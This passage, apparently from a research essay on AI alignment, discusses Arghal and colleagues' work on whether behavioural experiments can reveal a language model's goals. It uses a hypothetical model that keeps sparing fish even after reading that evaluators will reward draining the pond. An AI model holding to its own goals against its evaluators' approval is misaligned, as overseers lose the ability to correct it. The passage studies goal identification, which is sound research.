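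Arghal and colleagues note an older result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design its environments and the agent sees everything relevant, chooses optimally and generalises perfectly. They think language models are unlikely to meet the conditions on the agent, but experiments could still support a more modest claim. Suppose a model spares the fish with many unaware authors, stops favouring either letter when the program is off, and still spares the fish after reading that its evaluators will reward it for draining the pond. The experimenter could then say that the survival of the fish predicts the model's choices better than the author's wishes or the evaluators' approval, but would not yet know whether the model would also spare frogs.
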